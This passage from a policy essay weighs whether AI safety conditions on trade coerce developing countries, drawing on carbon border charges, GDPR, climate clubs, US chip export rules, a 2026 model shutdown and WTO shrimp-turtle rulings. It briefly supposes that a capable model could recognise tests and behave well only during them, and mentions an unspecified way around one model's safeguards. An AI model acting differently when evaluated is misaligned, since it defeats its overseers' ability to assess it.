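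Singh and Agarwal report that the EU wants 75% of the revenue, about €1.4 billion a year, for its budget. They point out that this sends money from developing countries to rich ones, although climate agreements commit rich countries to the reverse.

Defenders answer that the EU's carbon border charge treats everyone alike. Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in Germany's environment ministry, told an Indian news agency that a country which prices carbon at home needs some protection at the border. He said there would be no exceptions, even under American pressure (Business Standard's *India-EU FTA leaves carbon tax intact, talks to address concerns*). The EU also gives credit for a carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

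India has meanwhile kept negotiating. It concluded a trade deal with the EU in January 2026 without winning an exemption from the carbon charge, but the EU promised to extend to India any flexibility it grants other countries, according to Mint's *EU carbon tax is ‘inviting disaster’, says Piyush Goyal* (2026). ICRIER, an Indian research council, estimates that the charge could cut steel exports to the EU by 24%. On 2024 iron and steel sales of $5.4 billion, that would be about $1.3 billion a year. The loss would hurt the mills, but it would be a tiny fraction of India's economy, so the country can withstand it and keep objecting. Sales fell by 13% in the first four months, but that period is too short to separate the effect of the charge from ordinary swings in the steel trade.

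According to The Tribune's *India-EU FTA must address impact of carbon tax, suggests Jairam Ramesh* (2026), the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, expects many exporters to cut prices by 15–22% so that their European customers can cover the EU's carbon charge. It expects the cost of verification to hurt small firms most. The EU considered exempting the least developed countries from the charge but decided against it.

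India's argument from responsibility applies even more strongly to frontier AI, because most developing countries have never trained a frontier model, whereas India has emitted some of the carbon. The complaint about revenue applies less well, because a safety condition collects no tax, but money could still flow from developing countries to rich ones if Kenyan firms had to pay American or British laboratories for tests.

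### Data protection

EU data-protection law provides evidence on what it costs a firm to comply and what it costs a country to lack approval.

Chen, Frey and Presidente's 2022 working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* gives the best-known estimate of the cost to firms. It compared firms more and less exposed to the European market, across 61 countries and 34 industries, before and after the GDPR took effect. Exposed firms' profits fell by about 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were mostly unaffected. This fits the complaint that foreign rules favour incumbents, who can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales.

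The Nairobi firm would probably face a lighter burden under the EU's rules for AI models, because the heaviest duties apply to whoever trained the model. If a rule required every firm that adapts a model to commission its own safety tests, the GDPR figures would be a much better guide to its costs.

An EU adequacy decision is the closest thing to an AI certificate for countries. The study of adequacy and digital trade that ITIF cites also found that approved countries' trade costs fell by up to 9%, which suggests what an uncertified country might forgo. But the EU has mostly approved countries that were already rich or closely tied to Europe, and their trade might have grown anyway.

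ITIF also says that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. This is poor evidence about the GDPR, because the GDPR took effect only in 2018 and the figure covers data restrictions of every kind, including ones that governments adopted for their own reasons.

### What governments would have to build

A country certificate would put much of the cost of compliance on the state, and the first attempt to measure states' preparedness suggests that few would pass a demanding test. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese researchers wrote with contributors from several other countries, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. The researchers searched public laws, budgets, test results and official reports up to the end of August 2026, rather than polling governments, and judged whether each country had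 relatively stable arrangements for each task.

Countries did best at setting up institutions, with stable arrangements in 51% of the assessments, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability. Only six of the 24 countries had a stable system for reporting AI incidents, and only five could reliably control how companies deploy risky systems.

High-income countries scored much higher overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorer group scored about the same, though the poorer group was especially weak in technical evaluation. The poorer group consisted of only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. India has a large technology industry and a national AI safety institute, so an average that includes it is a poor guide to Malawi. The researchers warn against applying the results to other countries or treating them as a ranking. They also chose countries partly for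 the public information available, which probably makes the poorer group look better than it is, and the laws countries publish may not be enforced.

Rich countries also fall short. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, so if only six of the 24 have stable incident reporting, at least seven high-income countries lack it. By the same reasoning, at least eight lack reliable control over deployment. A club that required both would have to reject many of its likely founders or admit them on a promise to comply later. If it accepted promises from Italy but demanded proof from Ethiopia, it would struggle to rebut the charge of imperialism.

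Nobody has published a credible price for meeting such a standard. The cost would depend on whether a country had to build its own technical agency or could use the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose. Either way, the money would come out of tight budgets. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) is about subsidies for AI industries, but the high public debt and limited room for new spending it describes would also limit safety agencies.

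### Why a club penalises outsiders

If joining costs money and outsiders benefit anyway, a sensible government may prefer to stay out and be protected for free. But if every government stays out, the club never forms and can't protect anyone.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions, each joining only if it benefited, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. A tariff of a few per cent could sustain a large club with a modest carbon price. A high carbon price made membership so expensive that even the largest tariffs could not reliably keep regions in.

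Nordhaus's tariff would charge non-members the same rate on a shirt as on a steel beam, regardless of the carbon in each. He thought a charge on carbon content would be complicated and would put too little pressure on governments to join. The EU's charge is therefore not a climate club in his sense, because it taxes the carbon in Indian steel whether or not India belongs to a club. The AI import ban is somewhere between the two, because it applies only to AI products but depends on the country's status.

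The case for a penalty is weaker for AI than for climate in one respect. Every region in Nordhaus's model emits carbon, so each new member can help cut emissions, but a country that trains no frontier models would add little to the other members' safety by joining.

### The joining calculation

A government deciding whether to join has to estimate the safety it would gain as a member (B) and the cost of complying (C). It also has to estimate the protection it would get anyway as an outsider (B'), because the club has made models safer everywhere, and the trade it would lose by staying out (L).

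A state joins if the value of joining, B - C, is greater than the value of staying out, B' - L. But it is better off than in a world with no club, which counts as zero, only if B is greater than C. A state can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

The table uses invented numbers to show what a developing country would do if B were 100, C were 150, B' were 80 and L were 800, all in millions of dollars a year. It also shows what changes if compliance gets cheaper or the club drops its penalty.

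| Invented case ($ million) | Value of joining | Value of staying out | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 150, L = 800 | -50 | -720 | Joins, and is worse off than with no club |
| C = 40, L = 800 | 60 | -720 | Joins, and is better off than with no club |
| C = 150, L = 0 | -50 | 80 | Stays out |
| C = 40, L = 0 | 60 | 80 | Stays out and relies on the others |

In the first case, the government acts rationally by joining, but its citizens are $50 million a year worse off than if the club did not exist. Compliance could cost as much as $820 million before the country would do better outside the club, so the founders have little reason to keep compliance costs low.

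Cutting the compliance cost C to 40 turns the loss into a gain of 60. The founders could do this by simplifying the standard, sharing inspectors, or covering poorer members' compliance costs, as the Multilateral Fund does under the ozone treaty.

Defenders of penalties can point to the last row, where the country would benefit from joining the club but would benefit more from staying out, so it stays out. If every other country were in the same position, the club would collapse and each would end up with zero instead of 60. Any penalty over 20 would prevent this.

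That is far less than 800, which suggests limiting the penalty so that L is no greater than B'. Staying out would then leave a state at least as well off as it would be with no club. A state would join only if membership were better still, so joining wouldn't leave it worse off either. In the example, a penalty of 50 would bring the country in if compliance cost 40 but leave it free to refuse if compliance cost 150. A penalty of 800 would bring it in either way.

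Real numbers would be much harder to get. The grey-list and carbon studies give a rough idea of L, but B and B' depend on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The calculation also ignores how costs and benefits are divided within a country. Kenya's software exporters, for example, might gain from certification while taxpayers paid for it and everybody shared the safety benefit.

### Threat or offer

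Critics would say that the country in the first case joined under threat, while defenders would say that it accepted an offer from the club. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) explains how both can describe the same event. In his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make the other person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer therefore depends on that baseline, and "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen.

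In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

Critics of an AI club use existing market access as the baseline. The country's firms already sell abroad, so it starts at zero. The club then leaves it a choice between -50 and -720, both worse than its current position, so on this baseline the club has made a threat.

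Defenders use what an exporter is entitled to as the baseline, and nobody is entitled to sell unsafe products. If the country was never entitled to the trade, losing it is not an injury, and the baseline is already -720. Membership raises the country to -50, an improvement of 670, so the club is making an offer.

Each baseline has implications its supporters don't want. If existing access is the baseline, any new safety rule, including the pesticide limit on South African oranges, is a threat to existing sellers. This baseline also does little for countries that have yet to build an AI industry, since a firm that has never exported has no access to lose. It mostly protects established exporters, many of which are in rich countries.

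The defenders' baseline justifies excluding fewer products than they tend to admit. Nobody has a right to sell unsafe products, but a ban based on a country's status also shuts out safe ones. Suppose that only $50 million of the $800 million in lost trade involves products with a real safety problem, and the rest involves products such as email assistants. A club that excluded only the dangerous products would leave the country at $80 million minus $50 million, or $30 million. Joining would leave it at -$50 million, a loss by comparison. In that case, the broad ban is a threat even on the defenders' own principle.

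When the two baselines lead to different answers, Nozick uses the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner's proposal is a threat. An exporting country prefers its existing access, so Nozick's rule would support the critics.

But a threat can be justified, as when a health inspector tells a restaurant to clean its kitchen or close. An offer can also be unfair. A boatman who demands a drowning man's house in return for rescuing him is making an unfair offer. A critic who establishes that the club is threatening Kenya therefore still has to show that the threat is unjustified. That depends mostly on how much danger the condition removes and whether the penalty falls on the products that cause the danger.

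The government in the first case does choose whether to join, in the sense that it weighs two options and takes the better one, but it can't get back to zero by any decision of its own. India is much freer because it can go on selling steel and pay the charge.

### Why a long list of members proves little

If an AI club is ever founded and 150 countries join, that number won't show whether they joined freely, though supporters will probably cite it as proof of consent and critics as proof of pressure. The country in the example joins both when membership leaves it 50 worse off and when membership leaves it 60 better off, and an outside observer would see the same decision in each case.

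A low number would be just as ambiguous, because without a penalty the country stays out whether the club would help or harm it.

Other facts would be better evidence of whether countries joined freely. A country that applied before the founders announced any penalty presumably wanted to be a member. If members with a real vote chose to keep the penalty after joining, that would suggest they saw it as a way to stop free riding, although some might simply not want their competitors to escape a cost they had already paid. The most informative test would be to suspend the penalty for a few years and see who left, but the founders of a club that relied on it would be unlikely to agree.

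## Whether safety conditions deepen technological dependence

A country can join an AI club willingly and still become more dependent on foreign technology. Critics of safety conditions describe four ways this could happen. Testing and paperwork cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so the rules favour large firms, most of them foreign. Governments that control chips and closed models can withhold both from countries that don't qualify. Limits on open-weight models would remove the cheapest way to build AI locally. Only people with access to a model can test it, so everyone else has to rely on their judgement of what is safe.

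These effects could reinforce one another. If Kenya's universities can't get chips or models, they can't run safety tests, and Kenya then has little evidence to offer when other states decide what the tests should be. Those states will write tests that suit their own laboratories, and a Kenyan firm will find those tests harder to pass.

Governments have taken enough relevant measures since 2025 to test this argument. Most were American, and most had too little to do with safety to support it.

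### American limits on chips

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips countries could buy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that 18 allies faced no limit. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* counts about 120 other countries in a middle tier. These countries were generally capped at about 50,000 advanced chips each, but a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with Washington's. Individual companies could buy more if they met American security standards.

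The cap of 50,000 chips would hardly have affected Malawi. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, and 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion at roughly $30,000 each. But the same cap applied to India, which has 1.4 billion people and an AI industry to supply.

Safety was one of the stated reasons for the rule. The White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. But in the same document, it also said it was essential that the world's AI run "on American rails" and praised the rule for "keeping frontier training at home", so other countries' reliance on American suppliers was one of the aims. The conditions also fit security better than safety. Buyers had to protect chips and models from theft and diversion, but none of the conditions the White House listed concerned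 whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, says the decision followed complaints from other countries and the technology industry. Nvidia and Oracle also opposed the rule, which probably helped the middle-tier countries. The caps never took effect, so they can't have deepened any country's dependence.

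A draft rule from early 2026 was more openly commercial. It would have required buyers of the largest chip clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Export licences for the United Arab Emirates had already required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar the country spent on its own AI data centres. A poorer country would have struggled to fund both its own data centres and investment in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

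Another rule did take effect, on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Washington's stated reason is a "higher-than-normal" risk that buyers there will divert chips to countries such as China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add more countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

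This rule is likely to deepen dependence in much the way critics describe. American-headquartered companies don't need the licence if they report their shipments. A Malaysian telecoms firm or an Indonesian government project that wants its own chips needs one, while a firm that rents computing power from an American cloud provider can carry on largely as before. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, says that "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits" suffers. The rule pushes these countries from owning chips towards renting them from American companies, which can end the service.

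But it isn't fair to blame AI safety standards for this dependence. When American officials review a chip export licence, they consider how effective the receiving country's own export controls are. This resembles certifying the country, except that they are checking whether its chips leak to China. Indonesia could adopt the strictest model testing in Asia and still need a licence for chips.

### The Mythos shutdown

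Both Anthropic and the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, and their reasons differed.

Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April, Anthropic gave an early version only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair their systems. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and required them all to meet its security requirements. They included Indian agencies that protect banks and power supplies, according to an unnamed official quoted in The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said it restricted access for safety, and this was probably the real reason, since a company gives up sales by holding back a product. Still, the first participants were American and British, and Anthropic, a private company, decided when India got access.

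On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter cited national security without giving details. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everybody. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Mythos 5 returned two weeks later for a list of trusted American organisations. After the government lifted the order at the end of June, Fable 5 went back on general sale and Anthropic began arranging access to Mythos for some foreign partners.

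Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which would be a safety reason for the order. But the order was poorly suited to that danger, because the same method would work just as well for Americans, and the order did not bar them from using the models. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same software flaws, though it is not a neutral source, since it was also fighting the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Officials may have had better evidence than they shared, but based on what is public, "national security" describes the order better than "safety" does.

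Anthropic's model shutdown showed India, the company's second-largest market, its technological dependence. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes calls for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and for wider use of open-source and Chinese models. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reports that the government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. In mid-July India's IT secretary was still negotiating for Mythos, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), so the report that Indian agencies already had it may have been premature. American export restrictions remained an obstacle.

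The order also affected regulators and testers. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, the EU won an offer of access to Mythos, but lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. The episode supports the critics' worry about who gets to test, and if the EU can lose access to a model so quickly, Kenya has little reason to count on keeping it. Yet the obvious remedy is itself a safety condition that would require developers to give qualified foreign evaluators access.

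### Pax Silica and the trade agreements

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and semiconductors, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. India became its twelfth member on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that the twelve members will decide who gets advanced chips, while the countries that signed the summit's declaration got only principles. It quotes Jacob Helberg, who signed for the United States, as saying that Pax Silica "is not about China, but about America".

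The agreement's stated purpose is to secure supply, and its likely purpose is to reduce reliance on China. Neither makes it a safety agreement. For India, it may mean replacing some dependence on Chinese factories with more dependence on American chips. India chose this and may have judged it worthwhile.

It is hard to say what India has gained. It escaped the November licence requirement, but Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a more mundane reason for this in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He mentions India's membership, then says the question for India has so far been whether its electricity grid can support data centres, not whether it passes chips on to China.

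The technology clauses in American trade agreements are more direct. In *Trump's 'Agreements on Reciprocal Trade' (ARTs) threaten equitable access to the internet*, Suttisome (2026) counts ten partners, including Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia. Most of the agreements require the partner to avoid suppliers that might compromise the security or intellectual property of its communications networks. El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia must also consult the United States about which suppliers are acceptable. Suttisome, writing for a digital rights group, sees the clauses as a way to keep out the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

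If that reading is right, the clauses could be expensive for the partners. The European Commission has found Chinese network equipment to be up to 60–70% cheaper than Western equivalents. The United States itself replaced only 12% of its Chinese equipment between 2019 and 2024, according to reports that Suttisome cites. Giving another government a say over a country's suppliers deepens dependence on almost any definition. But the clauses cover 5G masts and undersea cables, and the stated concern is network security, not the safety of language models.

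Signing did not earn Indonesia and Malaysia much trust either. Both agreed to consult Washington about their suppliers, yet both were on the November list. Similarly, a country that joins an AI safety club might find that its certificate does not secure market access.

### Complaints about data and prices

At the New Delhi summit, complaints about dependence were largely about money. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) reports a speech by Amitabh Kant, a former head of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Kant said that India contributes nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine their language models, and that the companies could eventually sell the improved models back at high prices. The figure is hard to assess, since "refine" could cover anything from paid labelling to ordinary users' chats. But Kant's conclusion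 that countries of the Global South should train models on their own data, for their own needs, doesn't depend on the figure.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, complained that many Kenyans find a ChatGPT subscription expensive at $20 a month, although Kenya is among the largest users of these subscriptions. That is $240 a year, roughly a tenth of the country's annual income per person. Thigo asked for prices that reflect local conditions. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, makes the same complaint on behalf of Africans who label data for AI companies at low wages and then pay the full international price for the product.

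Neither that price nor the taking of that data resulted from a safety rule. OpenAI could charge Kenyans $5 a month without breaking the EU's AI Act. Kant himself rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed, and said the real divide was between people who have access to AI and people who don't.

Safety rules could still raise prices if developers pass on the cost of testing. Developers might also leave a small market rather than test for it. Requiring them to prove that their safeguards work in Kiswahili is an attractive idea, but it carries both risks if Kenya imposes the requirement alone.

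The director of a Fudan University institute makes a broader charge in an opinion piece in Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's press group. He accuses a few Western countries of "digital colonialism 3.0", arguing that they are turning their lead in chips, cloud services and models into control over rules, and that developing countries will end up renting intelligence from a few foreign platforms. His main evidence is an American programme to export complete packages of hardware, models and services, for which the US Commerce Department reported 78 applications in July 2026.

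The worry about renting is reasonable, and it matches what is happening in Southeast Asia. But the author's accusation is about American industrial policy and has little to do with safety rules. He includes safety tools among the things governments should share. He also recommends China's open-source models and the World AI Cooperation Organization, without asking whether a country could become dependent on those.

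### What lighter rules would leave in place

Technological dependence long predates AI safety rules. Suttisome notes that in 2017, Chinese financing for communications networks in Africa already far exceeded the combined funding from African governments, multilateral agencies and the G7. A handful of American and Chinese companies had built most of the world's AI computing power before the EU could enforce any duty on frontier models.

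Lighter rules would not end this dependence. A country with no AI law still has to find the money, electricity and engineers for a data centre. When the Trump administration scrapped the 50,000-chip cap, a country that could afford only 500 chips could buy no more than before. The Free Market Foundation and its allies are right that bad rules can stifle a local industry, but repealing them does not provide the money to build one.

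Some safety rules reduce dependence, because part of depending on a technology is being unable to inspect it. The EU's documentation duties, for example, give the Nairobi firm technical information that it would be unlikely to get by asking. Kenya's regulator can read the published summaries of training data without spending anything on enforcement.

Muğurtay argues that a lack of conditions also does harm. He observes that China sells surveillance technology with few conditions, citing a Huawei project in Ghana. Where courts and oversight are weak, loose export rules leave citizens more exposed to misuse of the technology by their own government. That government may prefer to buy without conditions, so the interests of a developing country's government and its citizens can differ.

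The critics' case is stronger on compliance costs, which fell hardest on small technology firms under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act does not impose its heaviest duties on such firms, but the November chip rule protects them less. Data centre operators anywhere may have to show who owns and controls their customers. Holland & Knight call this a significant burden, while Fedasiuk thinks it could be as simple as collecting basic customer information. Even if he is right, it will be a greater burden for a Thai company with one site than for Amazon.

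### Open-weight models as a way out

If the United States cut Kenya off from American models, the Nairobi firm could download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it with its own hotel emails and run it on a local or rented server. No government could switch off the firm's copy. The firm could also retrain the model on Kiswahili without permission, and having an open-weight alternative would help it bargain over price with an American supplier.

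Companies did something like this during the June shutdown. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that the AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open-source models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

How much a user gives up by using a weaker model depends on the task. While India's computer emergency team waited for Mythos, it tested software with alternative models, which an official roughly estimated in July 2026 to have 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. That figure is only a loose guide to how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because it covers one kind of work and the alternatives may not all have been open or Chinese. A hotel guest asking about breakfast wouldn't notice such a gap, but a bank would if its attackers had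 the better model.

The models that Chinese companies publish also rely on American technology more than they seem to. Fedasiuk says Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, and he cites research finding that nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on frontier chips. The November rule is meant to close that route. If it works, published models will remain available, but later ones may arrive more slowly. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models at any time. A country that relies on these models therefore can't count on getting the next version. It also inherits the developer's choices. Muğurtay notes, for example, that DeepSeek's model refuses some questions about Tiananmen Square or answers them with the official line.

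The US government has not so far restricted the publication of open models. The diffusion rule restricted only the weights of advanced closed models, and the November rule removed that control.

The critics' strongest argument is that a stricter safety rule could remove open-weight models as a way out of dependence. Developers can do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model after release, so a condition on market access that actually required them to prevent it would amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models. Poor countries would lose something that rich ones can buy elsewhere, and their dependence would deepen even though safety was the real reason for the rule. That loss would be tolerable if the ban covered only models that failed a test for a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen. The Nairobi firm does not need those models and could keep using older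 and weaker ones. A ban on open weights in general would be much harder to defend.

Access to Chinese models weakens the charge of imperialism. A country that can fall back on a decent Chinese model loses less when a club withholds American ones, so the club has less power to coerce it into joining. The club also can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so its members stay exposed to whatever outsiders do with those models. The club's founders could respond by raising the penalty for staying out, which would strengthen the charge again, or by bringing China in, which would mean sharing control of the rules.

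Switching to a Chinese model may not help exporters, though. If the club admits only products whose underlying model comes from a certified country, and China has no certificate, the Nairobi firm would lose its German and Spanish clients by switching. The switch that frees it from an American export ban could subject it to a European import ban. A country whose firms sell mostly at home can accept that, but Kenya would have to decide how much it wants to sell software to Europe.

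## What trade law requires of conditions imposed on other countries

A country can share a safety goal and still object that a less restrictive rule would achieve it. World Trade Organization (WTO) law has tests for judging that objection, but no WTO ruling has applied them to an AI safety rule. The closest precedent is a dispute about shrimp and sea turtles, in which the United States approved or rejected whole countries, much as an AI safety club would.

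### The shrimp ban

Sea turtles get caught in shrimp trawlers' nets and drown. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers either to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net, or to limit how long they dragged their nets. Two years later Congress extended the policy abroad by banning imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the US government had certified the country they came from.

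The WTO Appellate Body's ruling in the case, *United States* (1998), describes two ways a country could qualify for a certificate. A country whose fishing posed no threat to turtles, perhaps because none lived in its waters, was supposed to get one without its government doing anything. Any other country needed a regulatory programme comparable to the American one, with credible enforcement.

At first the ban covered only 14 countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. Then, in December 1995, an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide by May 1996, which gave other countries about four months. India, which had about 47,000 mechanised nets, complained to the WTO along with Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand.

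### Why the ban failed in 1998

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, forbids most import bans but makes exceptions for certain purposes, such as protecting human life or conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government that relies on an exception must show that its measure serves that purpose. It also may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

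The panel that first heard the case ruled against the United States for making market access depend on other countries' conservation policies. That reasoning would have ruled out almost any AI certificate, but the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected it. The Appellate Body reasoned that most of the exceptions could cover a demand that exporters follow some policy of the importing country, so they would be nearly useless if every such demand were illegal. It also found a sufficient link between the turtles and the United States, because turtles migrate and all five protected species occur in American waters. It did not decide whether a government may protect something with no link to its territory.

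The United States lost anyway because of how it ran the scheme. Officials certified only countries whose programme was essentially the same as the American one, whatever the local conditions. They also turned away shrimp caught with the approved devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The WTO Appellate Body took this as a sign that the ban was more about getting other governments to adopt American rules than about saving turtles.

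The United States also treated countries unequally. It negotiated a turtle convention with its neighbours in the Americas, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after the ban had taken effect against them. The 14 favoured countries got more time and more help with the technology. The Appellate Body accepted that an American court had caused the short deadline, but held that a state is also responsible for the acts of its courts.

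The procedure was also poor. A country that applied for a certificate had no formal chance to reply to arguments against its application. If officials refused, they gave no reasons, offered no appeal and did not notify the country, which had to infer the refusal when its name was missing from a published list.

### Why the revised ban passed in 2001

The United States kept the law and rewrote the guidelines in July 1999. A country could now qualify without excluder devices if its own programme protected turtles about as well. Officials promised to explain a preliminary refusal and consider the country's answer. The new guidelines also allowed imports of shrimp caught with the devices in the waters of uncertified countries. Meanwhile, the United States joined and helped pay for talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

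Malaysia was the only country to appeal against the revised ban, according to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001). It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before imposing any ban, because otherwise any government could offer to negotiate over its own standards, wait for the talks to fail and then impose the standards legally. The Appellate Body replied that such a duty would give every negotiating partner a veto. The United States only had to make negotiating efforts comparable to those it had made with its neighbours, and the revised ban was lawful as long as serious, good-faith efforts continued.

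Trade law therefore allows a condition to affect another country's internal affairs if the condition accepts different methods that work about as well, and if the importing state has negotiated seriously with all the affected countries and treats them evenly. Malaysia's objection still has some force, because a country can negotiate without success and then have to meet a goal that someone else chose. It can choose how to meet that goal, which answers the complaint about copying foreign laws but not the complaint about having no say.

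### Applying the shrimp rulings to AI

An AI club that refused every product developed even partly in an uncertified country would repeat the worst feature of the original shrimp ban, which excluded shrimp caught in an uncertified country's waters even if the boat used the required turtle excluder device. The club would likewise exclude the Nairobi firm's harmless email assistant, which is built on an American model, if Kenya were uncertified.

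A club would have a stronger legal case if it accepted oversight systems comparable in effectiveness to its own. India could then argue that its existing regulators catch dangerous models as reliably as a licensing law would. But comparing results is much harder for AI than for fishing. Officials can estimate how many turtles a fleet catches, but they can't count the pandemics a regulator has prevented. They would be tempted to compare statutes and staff numbers instead, and could easily go back to requiring other countries to copy the club's system.

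The link to the importing country is easy to show for some AI risks. A pathogen or a cyberattack can reach Germany from anywhere, much as turtles swim into American waters. The harm from a Kenyan lender's unfair credit scores stays in Kenya, so Germany would have a weaker legal case for making Kenya regulate them, even if many Kenyans would welcome it.

Negotiating only with friendly countries would also be risky. If large markets made the Paris Call an import condition, countries that had no part in the talks could cite the shrimp case against it. The EU's duties on sellers are less vulnerable to such a challenge because they bind developers, wherever they are based, rather than governments.

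### The necessity test

The shrimp ban only had to "relate to" conservation, but an AI rule would more naturally rely on the exception for protecting life or health, which covers only measures that are "necessary". In an appendix on trade law, Trager and colleagues list four things WTO judges consider: how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

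A Korean rule on beef shows how the last part works. Korea made shops choose between selling imported and domestic beef, to stop them passing off cheap foreign beef as Korean. In 2000 the Appellate Body accepted that fraud was a real problem, but found that Korea had not shown why inspections, fines and record-keeping would not be enough for beef when it relied on them for other products.

Trager and colleagues think the trade controls in their certification plan would probably pass the test. They reasonably take the importance of the goal as given, and say it would help justify a heavy restriction. They concede that how much the controls contribute to the goal, and whether there are alternatives, depends on the design. But they expect the controls to follow internationally agreed standards, and conclude that such controls would likely pass "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks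 from AI".

That condition assumes much of what a club would have to prove. Barring the Nairobi firm's assistant would contribute little to safety, because the underlying model would not change and Kenya has no frontier developers to regulate. The Appellate Body has also said that an import ban is ordinarily "the heaviest 'weapon'" a state has in trade. An obvious alternative for adapted products is to put duties on the seller and the original developer, as the EU does.

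The argument for certifying countries is stronger when the product is a frontier model. An alternative has to give the importing state the level of protection it has chosen, and a test at the border may not do that if a model can recognise tests and behave well during them. A regulator that has watched the developer throughout training knows more. Germany could reasonably refuse to rely on a single test of a very capable model from a country where nobody supervises developers, but it should still consider whether outside inspectors could supervise them instead.

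So the same certificate could be necessary for a frontier model and unnecessary for an email assistant. Even a necessary measure can still fail if it discriminates. The United States lost on that ground in 1998, although it had shown that its ban served conservation.

### When a club's standard is international

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules for goods, normally requires governments to base their rules on relevant international standards where they exist. If a rule has a legitimate aim and follows such a standard, WTO judges presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complainant has to show otherwise.

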